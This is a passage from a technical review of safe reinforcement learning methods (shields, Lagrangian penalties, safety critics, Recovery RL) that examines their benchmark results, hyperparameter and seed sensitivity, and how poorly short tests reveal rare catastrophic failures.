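An agent with a world model can practise in simulation, so it needs less real experience and has fewer chances to do harm. Goodall and Belardinelli note that algorithms without a model typically take 10 million steps to converge on Safety Gym, while those with one need 1 to 2 million on most tasks. Over 10 million steps, the usual cost limit allows 250,000 violations. On Point Goal at level 1, the SafeDreamer-like baseline had practically the same cost rate as that limit, but only 25,000 violations, because it trained for a tenth as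 long. AMBS reduced that number by a further factor of 2.7, so in this rough comparison the world model prevented more violations than the shield did.

But a world model doesn't make an agent cautious. *RECREG* reports results for four agents on the same three Safety Gym tasks, all built on DreamerV3, with five seeds each. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps, with the return in brackets:

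| Task | No safety method | Augmented Lagrangian | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 5.6% (22.2) | 1.1% (19.1) | 0.4% (16.7) | 0.5% (17.3) |
| Point Goal, level 2 | 18.8% (20.6) | 3.4% (12.7) | 1.3% (6.4) | 2.1% (7.9) |
| Car Goal, level 1 | 8.4% (17.4) | 4.4% (11.2) | 0.6% (7.3) | 0.4% (7.6) |

The Lagrangian penalty alone achieved nearly 90% of AMBS's reduction on the two Point tasks and half of it on Car Goal. Results vary so much between seeds that the difference between the penalty and either shield is less than twice its standard error on every task. RECREG's formal guarantee doesn't apply here either, because it allowed a 1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, which adds up to far more than 100%.

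The same paper also tested agents without a world model, on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Rule 1 forbids running out of oxygen, being hit, and surfacing without a diver. Rule 2 requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violations per 10,000 steps were:

| Method | World model | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 25.6 | 16.8 |
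| CPO | No | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| DreamerV3, no safety method | Yes | 5.3 | 17.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Yes | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | Yes | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | Yes | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Rule 1 mostly describes good play, so the agent that played better was also safer, even without a safety method. For rule 2, the world model alone made no difference, while the penalty and the shields all worked. But the penalised agent scored only 580 points under this rule, while AMBS scored 2,480 and RECREG 2,700. So on Seaquest, unlike on Safety Gym, the shields' advantage over the penalty was mainly in reward.

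### What a shield can guarantee when some failures are acceptable

A designer who can't rule out failure entirely may accept a small probability of it. Heck and colleagues prove that shields can't always keep both of their classical guarantees in this case. For any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave alone every policy that meets it.

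The example has five states. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on either side it can choose a safe action or a dangerous one that always ends in failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous action on just one side, whether left or right, stays within this limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always fails.

Suppose the agent is on the left and proposes the dangerous action. The shield can't observe what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the dangerous action only on the left. If it allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action on the right, and so interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only on the right.

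This proof covers any method that decides from the agent's history and its proposed action. An action filter with a safety critic therefore has the same limitation, even if the critic is perfect. A Lagrangian method does not, because it adjusts the whole policy using averages over many episodes.

Shields can still offer some weaker guarantees. An "optimistic" shield assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in situations that didn't arise. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it may let the failure probability exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about those situations. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield would allow.

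Heck and colleagues also define "saturated" shields, which enforce the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. In the coin-toss example, one such shield permits the dangerous action only on the left. They approach a saturated shield step by step, starting from a classical one. The program takes an action from the agent's past behaviour, calculates the worst failure probability if the shield allowed it, and adds the action if the limit still holds. The program can do this between episodes, but updating the shield during an episode can make the shield unsafe.

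They compared these shields with an older type that blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. That type has no overall guarantee, because small risks add up. An extra risk of 1% at each of 100 steps leads to failure 63% of the time. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, the results for an agent that ignored safety were:

| Shield | Failure probability | Actions allowed |
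|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Blocks only much riskier actions | 24.0% | Almost 100% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The two constructed shields stayed within the limit and were far more permissive than the classical one. With an agent that moved at random, however, they were barely more permissive. They also need the true probabilities for the whole environment, which nobody has for a robot in Safety Gym.

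### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ most in where their information about danger comes from. A classical shield gets it from an engineer, Recovery RL from recorded failures, and most of the others from failures during training:

| Method | Model supplied | Rule or signal supplied | Failures before the task | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Abstract model of what can happen | Formal safety rule | None | None if the model is correct |
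| Shields of Heck and colleagues | Full model with probabilities | Bad states and a failure limit | None | Within the limit for shields that guarantee it |
| AMBS, and RECREG with a world model | None | Labels or a rule for unsafe behaviour | None | Needed to learn the model and backup policy |
| Conservative safety critic | None | Failure signal and limit | None, though recordings help | Needed to learn the critic |
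| SQRL | None, but a safer setting for practice | Failure signal and threshold | Needed during practice | Fewer, but not zero |
| Recovery RL | None | Failure signal and threshold | Hundreds to thousands in the original tests | Fewer, but not zero |
| Lagrangian methods | None | Cost signal and limit | None | Needed to learn costs and adjust the penalty |

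## How far do rankings depend on hyperparameters and seeds?

Changing the hyperparameters, which are settings the designer chooses before training, can reverse the order of two methods, especially when they are ranked by reward. The final cost of a Lagrangian method usually depends less on its settings, because the multiplier keeps adjusting until the cost is near the limit. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can also end very differently, and several papers on safety critics ran only three or four seeds.

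The largest studies of hyperparameter settings cover Lagrangian and related methods on Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX tasks. In those studies, a violation means a cost above the limit. The one such study of Recovery RL uses a single task, where a violation is a failed episode.

### What each setting does

| Setting | Used by | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Penalised reward | Unsafe behaviour pays off | The agent learns little |
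| Multiplier start value | Lagrangian methods, CSC, SQRL | Violations early in training | Low reward |
| Multiplier learning rate | Lagrangian methods, CSC, SQRL | The penalty arrives late | Oscillation or excessive caution |
| PID gains | PID Lagrangian | The cost stays over the limit | The multiplier jumps between extremes |
| Risk threshold | Action filters, Recovery RL | Safe actions are blocked | Dangerous actions pass |
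| Critic discount | All safety critics | Warnings come too late | Safe and unsafe states look alike |
| Strength of conservatism | CSC, MICE, CAL, CAP | Danger is underestimated | The agent gives up reward |

These settings interact, and papers rarely use the same values. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a learning rate of 0.035 for the multiplier, CRAX uses 3, and the five-method comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2022) uses 0.00001.

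Much of this gap comes from the units. Spoor and colleagues multiply the rate by the excess cost per episode. CRAX multiplies it by the excess per step, so an excess of 20 in a 1,000-step episode counts as only 0.02. The 2022 comparison uses the critic's estimate of the cost instead of the measured cost.

### Tuning the multiplier

According to OmniSafe's documentation, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. In their 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate for two off-policy methods. They tested the ordinary Lagrangian method on a speed-limit task with a car, and FAC, which has a separate multiplier for each state, on a driving task. Higher rates could make performance dramatically worse, particularly for FAC. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* offers the explanation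 that when a network raises the multiplier in one state, it also changes the multiplier in others, which amplifies the usual oscillation.

Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's, and they used one 30 times lower. But a multiplier that changes slowly takes longer to respond when the agent first exceeds the limit, so a rate that gives a stable final policy may allow more violations during training.

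Spoor and colleagues tested whether a fixed multiplier could avoid these problems. They tried 25 values on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, all at level 1), with 10 seeds and 10 million steps per run. The best value differed from task to task, and reward fell at higher values. Some of the variation may come from differences in reward size, which they did not correct for. Stooke and colleagues had proposed such a correction in 2020 to make tuning easier.

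An ordinary adjustable multiplier matched the best fixed value on Circle and Goal and earned more reward on Button and Push. It also saves the designer a long search for the best value. However, training was less safe because the agent pursued reward first and came back within the limit later, whereas the agent with the fixed multiplier was more cautious throughout.

Spoor and colleagues also compared the ordinary update with PID control, using six seeds. The table shows how much of training was over the limit, counted from the point at which the cost first reached it:

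| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PID control was much better on two tasks, slightly worse on one and ineffective on Goal. But the test used only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at 0, and these may have been too small for Goal. If the cost stays 25 over the limit, the integral term raises the multiplier by 0.0025 per update, so the multiplier is only about 1.25 after 500 updates, or 10 million steps. Spoor and colleagues had tested fixed multipliers of up to 7.5 on the same task.

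Larger PID gains don't guarantee an advantage either. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, K_P was 0.1 and K_I was 0.01, which are 1,000 and 100 times the values that failed on Goal. The average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, found that PID control made performance less sensitive to settings.

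Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ADRC in January 2026, attribute the violations under both older update rules to parameter sensitivity and the multiplier's lag. They report that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%, but on the two tasks described earlier, PPO with ADRC spent about 40% less of training over the limit than PPO with an ordinary multiplier.

The ordinary and PID rules are both special cases of ADRC, so with unlimited tuning, ADRC could always do at least as well as either. A fair comparison therefore has to give all three rules the same number of tuning trials.

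### Is a risk threshold easier to set than a penalty?

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested sensitivity to hyperparameters on the simpler of their two block tasks, running each setting 10 times and comparing the final numbers of successes and violations. The fixed-penalty method, RCPO and Lagrangian relaxation were relatively sensitive to the size of the penalty. The model-based version of Recovery RL had few violations and kept succeeding over a range of thresholds when the discount factor was held fixed.

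A threshold has a practical advantage over a multiplier because it always lies between 0 and 1. Across all seven tasks, including the surgical robot, the thresholds chosen for Recovery RL ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. The multipliers chosen for Lagrangian relaxation ranged from 10 to 5,000, so a designer with a new task would have a much wider range to search.

But the threshold works together with the critic's discount factor γ, which can matter more. If a failure is certain, the two settings determine how many steps beforehand the recovery policy takes over:

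| Discount factor γ | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 steps | 4 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.85 | 11 steps | 8 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 36 steps | 27 steps | 20 steps |

The model-based version used a γ of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35 on this task. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 gives two more steps of warning, while raising γ to 0.95 instead gives 14 more. Robustness to the threshold therefore does not establish robustness to γ. Thananjeyan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the discount factors they considered, and they used values from 0.5 to 0.85 across the seven tasks.

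These settings probably help explain why Recovery RL beat Lagrangian relaxation in the original experiments but lost to a Lagrangian method in the 2022 comparison. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method for each task. Zhang and colleagues used the same discount factor and threshold throughout, to see how well the methods work without task-specific tuning. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the original simulations used 10 seeds and the difference was clear on four of the six tasks in the 2022 comparison.

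The original experiments show how well Recovery RL can perform after a search for good settings. The 2022 comparison gives an idea of what a designer might get without that search, though it also left out the pretraining.

The only hyperparameter tested for CSC is its conservative weight α. As described earlier, changing it a hundredfold made almost no difference. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also varied the failure limit, but that limit is part of the safety requirement, not a setting to optimise.

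### The cost holds steady while the reward changes

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three tasks at level 1: Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. They ran three seeds per setting. Some runs varied general learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, and others varied the settings specific to each safety method.

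PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on Point Push stayed between 24.6 and 25.1 whichever general setting was changed, but its reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2. The lowest reward came from removing the entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep the policy random, which encourages exploration.

The best result came from PPO's clip, which limits how far an update can shift the probability of an action. At the default of 0.3, PPO gains nothing from making an action more than 30% more or less likely in one round of updates. At 0.1, that margin is 10%, so the policy changes more cautiously. FOCOPS doesn't use a clip, so only the other three methods could benefit. Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 changed their rewards as follows:

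| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

With the default clip, FOCOPS was ahead on all three tasks. With the lower clip, all three PPO-based methods beat it on Point Push and Point Goal, although the differences on Point Goal were tiny. P3O also slightly beat FOCOPS on Reacher Reach. Final costs at the lower clip were between 22.1 and 25.9.

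Tuning FOCOPS as well would not have restored its lead on Point Push. Its best reward there was 71.2, after longer training with a different limit on policy changes. The change in ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three seeds, because all three PPO-based methods improved by about 50 points and a clip of 0.2 gave rewards in between.

This changes how to read the main CRAX results, which used the default clip of 0.3. FOCOPS won Point Push at level 1 with a reward of 64.3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned only 26.6. PPO-Lagrangian's low reward on this task came largely from the clip setting, which has nothing to do with safety, rather than from its caution. With a clip of 0.1, it earned more than the 64.5 that PPO without constraints earned at 0.3.

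Safety-specific settings usually mattered less. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate from 3 to 30 hardly changed its results on Point Goal, where reward went from 34.5 to 34.1 and cost from 24.5 to 25.0. On Reacher Reach, however, the same increase lowered reward from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised cost from 24.0 to 28.3.

This effect is milder than the one in the 2022 comparison. The methods in that comparison were off-policy and adjusted the multiplier using the critic's estimates, which may make a high rate more harmful.

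Some methods' costs varied with their hyperparameters. P3O ended with a cost of 49.8 on Reacher Reach when its policy learning rate was low. PPO-Sauté was the most sensitive method. It has a separate discount factor for the remaining safety budget, and raising this factor from 0.99 to 0.999 on Point Goal cut the cost from 93.6 to 0.2 but eliminated the reward.

Even for the steady methods, these figures describe only the end of training, and the sweeps did not measure violations earlier in training. The sweeps also provide no evidence on how settings affect action filters or recovery policies.

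### How many seeds are enough?

Papers usually report the average over several seeds, often with a 95% confidence interval. The interval reaches a certain distance either side of the average, called its half-width. For n runs, the standard formula is

half-width = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a factor that is larger for small samples, because a few runs give a poor estimate of s:

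| Seeds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, as a multiple of s | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of the number of seeds by training each of the eight CRAX algorithms with 20 seeds on each of the eight level 1 tasks, a total of 1,280 runs. With the results for reward and cost combined, the half-width was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

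With 10 seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful, so the intervals were about 30% even with 20 seeds.

With few seeds, the interval can also understate the uncertainty. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

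The sweeps may provide an example. With default settings and three seeds, P3O earned 31.4 on Reacher Reach after 500 million steps, but it earned 98.6 in the main results, which used 10 seeds and the same number of steps. How the scores were measured may explain part of the difference, but a designer who relied on the three-seed result would have badly underrated P3O.

The CRAX percentages don't apply directly to older papers, because they come from different tasks and algorithms and describe final scores rather than violations during training, but they are still a reason for caution. If one method averages 60 failures over three seeds and another averages 100, and each interval has a half-width of 40% of the mean, the intervals are 36 to 84 and 60 to 140. These overlap, so the apparent 40% reduction could be partly or entirely due to chance.

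The 2019 Safety Gym results also used three seeds, but they were averaged over 18 environments. If the errors in different environments are independent and of similar size, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √18, or about 4.2, so a half-width of 40% for one environment becomes roughly 9% for the average. That is easily precise enough to show that PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than PPO (0.245 against 1.0), but not to distinguish it from TRPO-Lagrangian (0.265).

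CSC's original experiments used four seeds on each of five tasks, so the exact size of the reduction on any one task, including the best case of 50%, deserves little confidence. The agreement between tasks is more convincing. If two methods were equally good and the tasks were independent, a given method would have only a 1 in 32 chance of coming out ahead on all five.

The evidence is weakest for COX-Q's driving results, which come from one seed, and Recovery RL's surgical robot results, which come from three runs per method. The threefold advantage on the robot is encouraging, but one unlucky run could change it considerably.

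### Violations that nobody counts

Researchers have to find good hyperparameters before the run they report, and the trial runs have safety violations too. Papers rarely include those violations in the total. Thananjeyan and colleagues, for example, tuned the penalties heavily and reported results for the best settings they found on each task.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations of a safety method, each with 100 failures during training. The best configuration then has 50 failures in the reported run. The total is

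20 × 100 + 50 = 2,050

but the paper reports 50, or about 2% of the failures. Now suppose a rival method works with its default settings and has 200 failures. It looks four times as dangerous in the paper, although it caused less than a tenth as many failures overall. If the researcher had tried every configuration with three seeds, the tuned method's total would have been 6,050.

The tuned method can still be the better choice if many later runs use the same settings. Each of those runs has 150 fewer failures than a run of the rival, so 14 runs make up for the 2,000 failures during tuning. This assumes the settings suit the later runs, but the best settings often change from task to task.

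In its search for a better clip, CRAX swept general settings for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, testing 11 configurations with three seeds each. Each of the 33 runs lasted 300 million steps, or 150,000 episodes. At an average safety cost of 25 per episode, the sweep would accumulate a total of about 124 million. A single run of the length used in the main results would accumulate about 6 million at the same average, roughly one-twentieth as much.

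A designer can tune a method in a simulator, where failures harm no one, before moving to a real robot. But a simulator never matches the robot exactly, so a threshold or penalty that works in simulation may not work on the robot. Any further tuning on the robot causes real failures. A method that works acceptably with its first settings may then be safer than one that performs better after tuning.

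Tuning can also make a method look safer than it is. Suppose all 20 configurations average 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs. If each is run once, the best run will have about 63 failures on average. The same effect makes a critic underestimate the cost of the action it picks. Researchers can remove the bias from tuning by rerunning the chosen configuration with new seeds and reporting only those runs, but the reported results then leave out the failures that happened during the search.

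## What can these results say about rare catastrophes?

The benchmark results provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Most test runs are far too short to contain one, and a critic can't learn the warning signs of an event that its data don't include. The results are still useful if catastrophes result from the same mistakes as the frequent, mild failures in the benchmarks, but none of the experiments described so far tests that assumption.

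In the calculations below, a failure is an episode that contains a catastrophe. The experiments used several simulated tasks and one real robot arm, each with its own definition of failure.

### Mild, frequent and repeatable

Unlike catastrophes, the unsafe events that benchmarks typically count are frequent, minor and recoverable. In Safety Gym, an agent can take 250,000 unsafe steps in one training run and still meet the usual limit. Even where a failure ends the episode, as in the original tests of conservative safety critics and Recovery RL, the next episode starts with an undamaged robot.

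A failure limit that seems strict for one episode can be loose over a robot's lifetime. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allowed failures in 3% of episodes. An agent at that limit has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 episodes without a failure. If the first failure destroys the only robot, training will almost certainly end early.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, treat failure as permanent and estimate how fast the chance of survival shrinks. For a long run of t steps, they use the approximation

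chance of survival ≈ k × φ(s) × ρᵗ

where k is a constant and φ(s) is higher for safer starting states. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every starting state, so it measures the safety of the policy as a whole.

The formula requires a very precise estimate of ρ. If k × φ(s) is 1, a ρ of 0.9999999 gives a 90% chance of surviving a million steps, while a ρ of 0.99999999 gives 99%. Ruling out the lower ρ with 95% confidence would take about 30 million steps without a failure.

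### Why a limit on average cost isn't enough

Suppose policy A scrapes the furniture 25 times in every episode, at a cost of 1 per scrape. Policy B never scrapes anything, but once in 40,000 episodes it causes damage a million times as bad as a scrape:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a typical episode | 25 | 0 |
| Cost of the worst episode | 25 | 1,000,000 |
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
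| 99th percentile of cost | 25 | 0 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 25 | 2,500 |

Both policies meet an expected-cost limit of 25. B's catastrophe would not occur in 97% of 1,280-episode tests, and the average cost measured in those tests would be 0. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier would fall to 0 while the measured cost was 0, so training would not penalize cost until after the catastrophe occurred.

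Safety Gym can't represent policy B because no step has a cost above 1. If a one-step collision destroys the robot once in a million episodes, it adds 0.000001 to the average cost per episode.

Ray and colleagues note that a CMDP can limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the expected cost. In their experiments, however, they limit only the expected cost, as do Tomilin and colleagues in the CRAX experiments.

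*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, a method that limits a high quantile of the cost so that a chosen share of episodes stays within the limit. This helps with moderately rare events. But policy B would meet a limit on the 99th percentile more easily than policy A, and only a limit set above the 99.9975th percentile would reveal policy B's risk.

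CVaR does separate the two policies, but it is hard to measure. In a test of 1,280 episodes, the worst 1% is about 13 episodes, and under policy B they would probably all have a cost of 0. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) notes more generally that a stricter CVaR level leaves fewer observations to estimate it from.

### What zero failures can prove

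The main CRAX results use 10 seeds and 128 test episodes for each trained policy. Suppose a method completes all 1,280 episodes without a catastrophe. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)¹²⁸⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.23%, or about one failure in 430 episodes. A handy approximation for n episodes without a failure is 3/n.

This bound applies to the average of the 10 policies, so one of them could fail in 2.3% of its episodes if the other nine never failed. Even if all 10 policies were perfectly safe, up to 26% of future training runs could produce a dangerous one.

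Much lower failure rates require much longer tests:

| True failure rate | Failure-free episodes needed to rule it out | Chance that 10,000 episodes contain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1% |

A Safety Gym run with the Point or Car robot lasts 10,000 episodes. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe in each episode, 99 out of 100 such runs will contain none.

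Comparing two methods takes even more data. If one fails once in a million episodes and the other twice, each needs about 23 million episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At failure rates of 1% and 2%, about 2,300 episodes each would be enough.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that random testing can miss rare failures in a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the training would have had a 7% chance of missing every fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training. In random tests, 36 never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36 against each other.

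Fast simulators make long tests practical. At its peak, CRAX simulates about a million steps per second on two of its tasks. Three million episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 50 minutes at that speed, not counting the time to compute the policy's actions. On a real robot, three million one-minute episodes would take nearly six years. Testing a finished policy in a simulator is therefore limited less by the number of episodes than by the simulator itself, because the test can reveal only failures that the simulator can produce.

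### A critic with no failures to learn from

In a critic's recursion, c is 1 only at a failure. If the data contain no failures, every target is a discounted copy of the critic's own estimate for the next step, and repeated updates shrink all the estimates towards 0. The critic then fits its data perfectly, and an action filter that relies on it allows every action.

A conservative critic like CSC's also raises its estimates for actions that the policy favours but the record rarely contains. By the tabular formula given earlier, an action that the policy chooses twice as often as it appears in the record, and that no failure has ever followed, gets an estimate of 0.5 whether it is dangerous or harmless.

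The correction measures how unfamiliar an action is, so it can miss the danger in a familiar action that has not yet caused an accident. Suppose a car regularly overtakes on blind bends and has never met oncoming traffic. If the policy overtakes there as often as the car did in the record, the estimated risk stays at 0. The correction also shrinks as the record fills with the current policy's own actions.

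Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) directly tested learning from data without violations in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They removed all the unsafe steps from recorded data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained several methods on the rest. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the agents learned only from the recordings. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 10.

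One of the methods, CCAC, uses conservative cost estimates, although its design differs from CSC's. It produced a safe policy on only three of the 17 tasks, and on all three its reward was no higher than the lowest in the recordings. CCAC also had the highest average cost of any method, but that ranking means little because one task accounts for nearly half of the total. Still, conservatism clearly did not make up for the missing violations.

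Recordings without violations can still contain states from which a violation is inevitable. Xue and colleagues give the example of a person who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have caused a collision. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a method with a related weakness. Its agent learns from a single bit, whether an episode ended in failure, and counts any stretch without an observed failure as survived.

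### Safer agents record fewer failures

Even if an agent fails often at first, its critic may later have no failures to learn from. Suppose the replay buffer keeps the latest million steps, or 1,000 episodes, and a failure ends the episode. If 3% of episodes end in failure, the buffer contains about 30 failures. At 0.1% it contains about one, and at one in a million it almost always contains none. The critic can then stop predicting failure in dangerous states while the policy still relies on those predictions.

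*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a critic designed with this problem in mind. It predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. The program stores safe and unsafe experience separately and draws a fixed proportion of each training batch from each store, so old failures keep appearing in the training data after the robot has become good at avoiding them.

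The fixed proportion helps the critic remember what danger looks like, but it can distort the probabilities. Suppose 0.1% of real experience is unsafe but half of every batch is. Without a correction, a state with a true danger of 0.1% gets an estimate of 50%. The critic may still rank states correctly, but a designer can't read its output as the chance of a catastrophe. (Ju and colleagues give less weight to unsafe examples when the failure is further away, which changes the figures but doesn't remove the distortion.)

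Ju and colleagues also tested the robot with noise in its actions, with pushes and on uneven terrain. Their method succeeded more often than both PPO trained under randomly varied conditions and PPO with a learned one-step filter. A longer prediction horizon made it easier to catch failures that build up slowly, but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious in changed conditions. These results support using critics under moderate disturbances, but they don't show how the critic would perform if falls were so rare that the agent had never recorded one.

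Some methods use disagreement between several critics as a sign of danger, but rare failures can weaken this signal too. *COP-Q* (2026) introduces a method that relies on how several critics' estimates vary together. When the safety signal was only a yes or no, the estimates became much more alike, the method lost its advantage over an ordinary pair of critics, and training became unstable for the simulated hopper and humanoid.

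*EigenSafe* has similar limits. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on examples of failure, that it may confuse safe states with unfamiliar ones, and that it can overestimate safety early in training. It also treats all failures as equally bad.

One study tested its method on a real robot arm that had to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan. Failures were not rare in the training data, which contained 203 failed attempts and 150 successful ones. At each step, the program generated 50 possible actions and ranked them by estimated safety. Choosing the tenth-safest action worked best. Choosing the top-ranked action worked less well, probably because actions with the highest safety scores were often unlike anything in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

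### Knowledge from outside the data

If an agent can't experience a catastrophe, someone has to describe one to it. In PROCO, a method from Xue and colleagues, a language model writes a cost function from a written description of the safety rule. The language model is told to make the rule stricter than the real one, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. PROCO then learns a model of the environment from the safe recordings and uses it to simulate what could happen next. The simulated violations give the critic the unsafe examples it lacks.

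Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods. Average cost below is relative to the safety threshold, so 1 is exactly at the threshold, and reward is on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the recordings:

| Method | Safe tasks (of 17) | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
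| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

This is strong evidence that outside knowledge can replace much of the missing experience, although the agents gave up at least half of their reward. But for each task, the researchers kept 100 unsafe samples to check the language model's cost function, and safety was poor without the checks against recorded data. A designer who has never observed a particular catastrophe can't run this check for it, and the language model may also leave that catastrophe out of the cost function.

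A different approach uses camera images to warn the agent. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each camera frame with descriptions such as a car about to hit a barrier. A PPO-Lagrangian agent uses the resulting danger score when updating its multiplier, so the multiplier can rise before the car has had many collisions.

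They tested the trained agents on simulated driving and navigation scenarios that training had not included. A catastrophe meant an episode with a cost above four times the limit:

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | With danger score |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 30% | 35% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 41% | 26% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33% | 31% |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, Car Reach | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| FormulaOne racing, level 2 | 2% | 8% |

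Only the improvement on the medium MetaDrive task is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 5 to 26 percentage points. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the 100 test episodes for each method came from only five trained policies. On the racing task, PPO-Lagrangian had few catastrophes because it barely moved.

These are useful tests under changed conditions, but a catastrophe that happens in a quarter of all episodes is not rare. The definition also depends on the sum of many ordinary costs, so a fatal crash that lasted one step would not count.

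In another experiment relevant to conservative critics, they replaced the danger score with a measure of how unfamiliar a state was. The racing agent then earned almost no reward and exceeded its cost limit in all three runs. This isn't a direct test of CSC, which implicitly uses a different measure of unfamiliarity, but it supports the point that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for danger.

Tetteh and Fleming also found that the MetaDrive simulator can reuse training scenarios in tests. By default it has 100 scenarios and selects one by taking the remainder after dividing the scenario number by 100. Scenario 10,007, which is supposedly new, is therefore the same as scenario 7, which the agent may have practised on. Before they fixed this, all methods had catastrophe rates of about 40%, and the difference on the medium task was not visible.

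### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Uesato and colleagues proposed a way to find rare failures without millions of random tests. During training, the program records each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. A neural network then learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. This network is much like an undiscounted safety critic, except that it rates whole episodes instead of single actions.

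The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns mainly from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. To search for a failure, the program generates many starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails. The median number of episodes needed was:

| Task | Random tests | Guided search |
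|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

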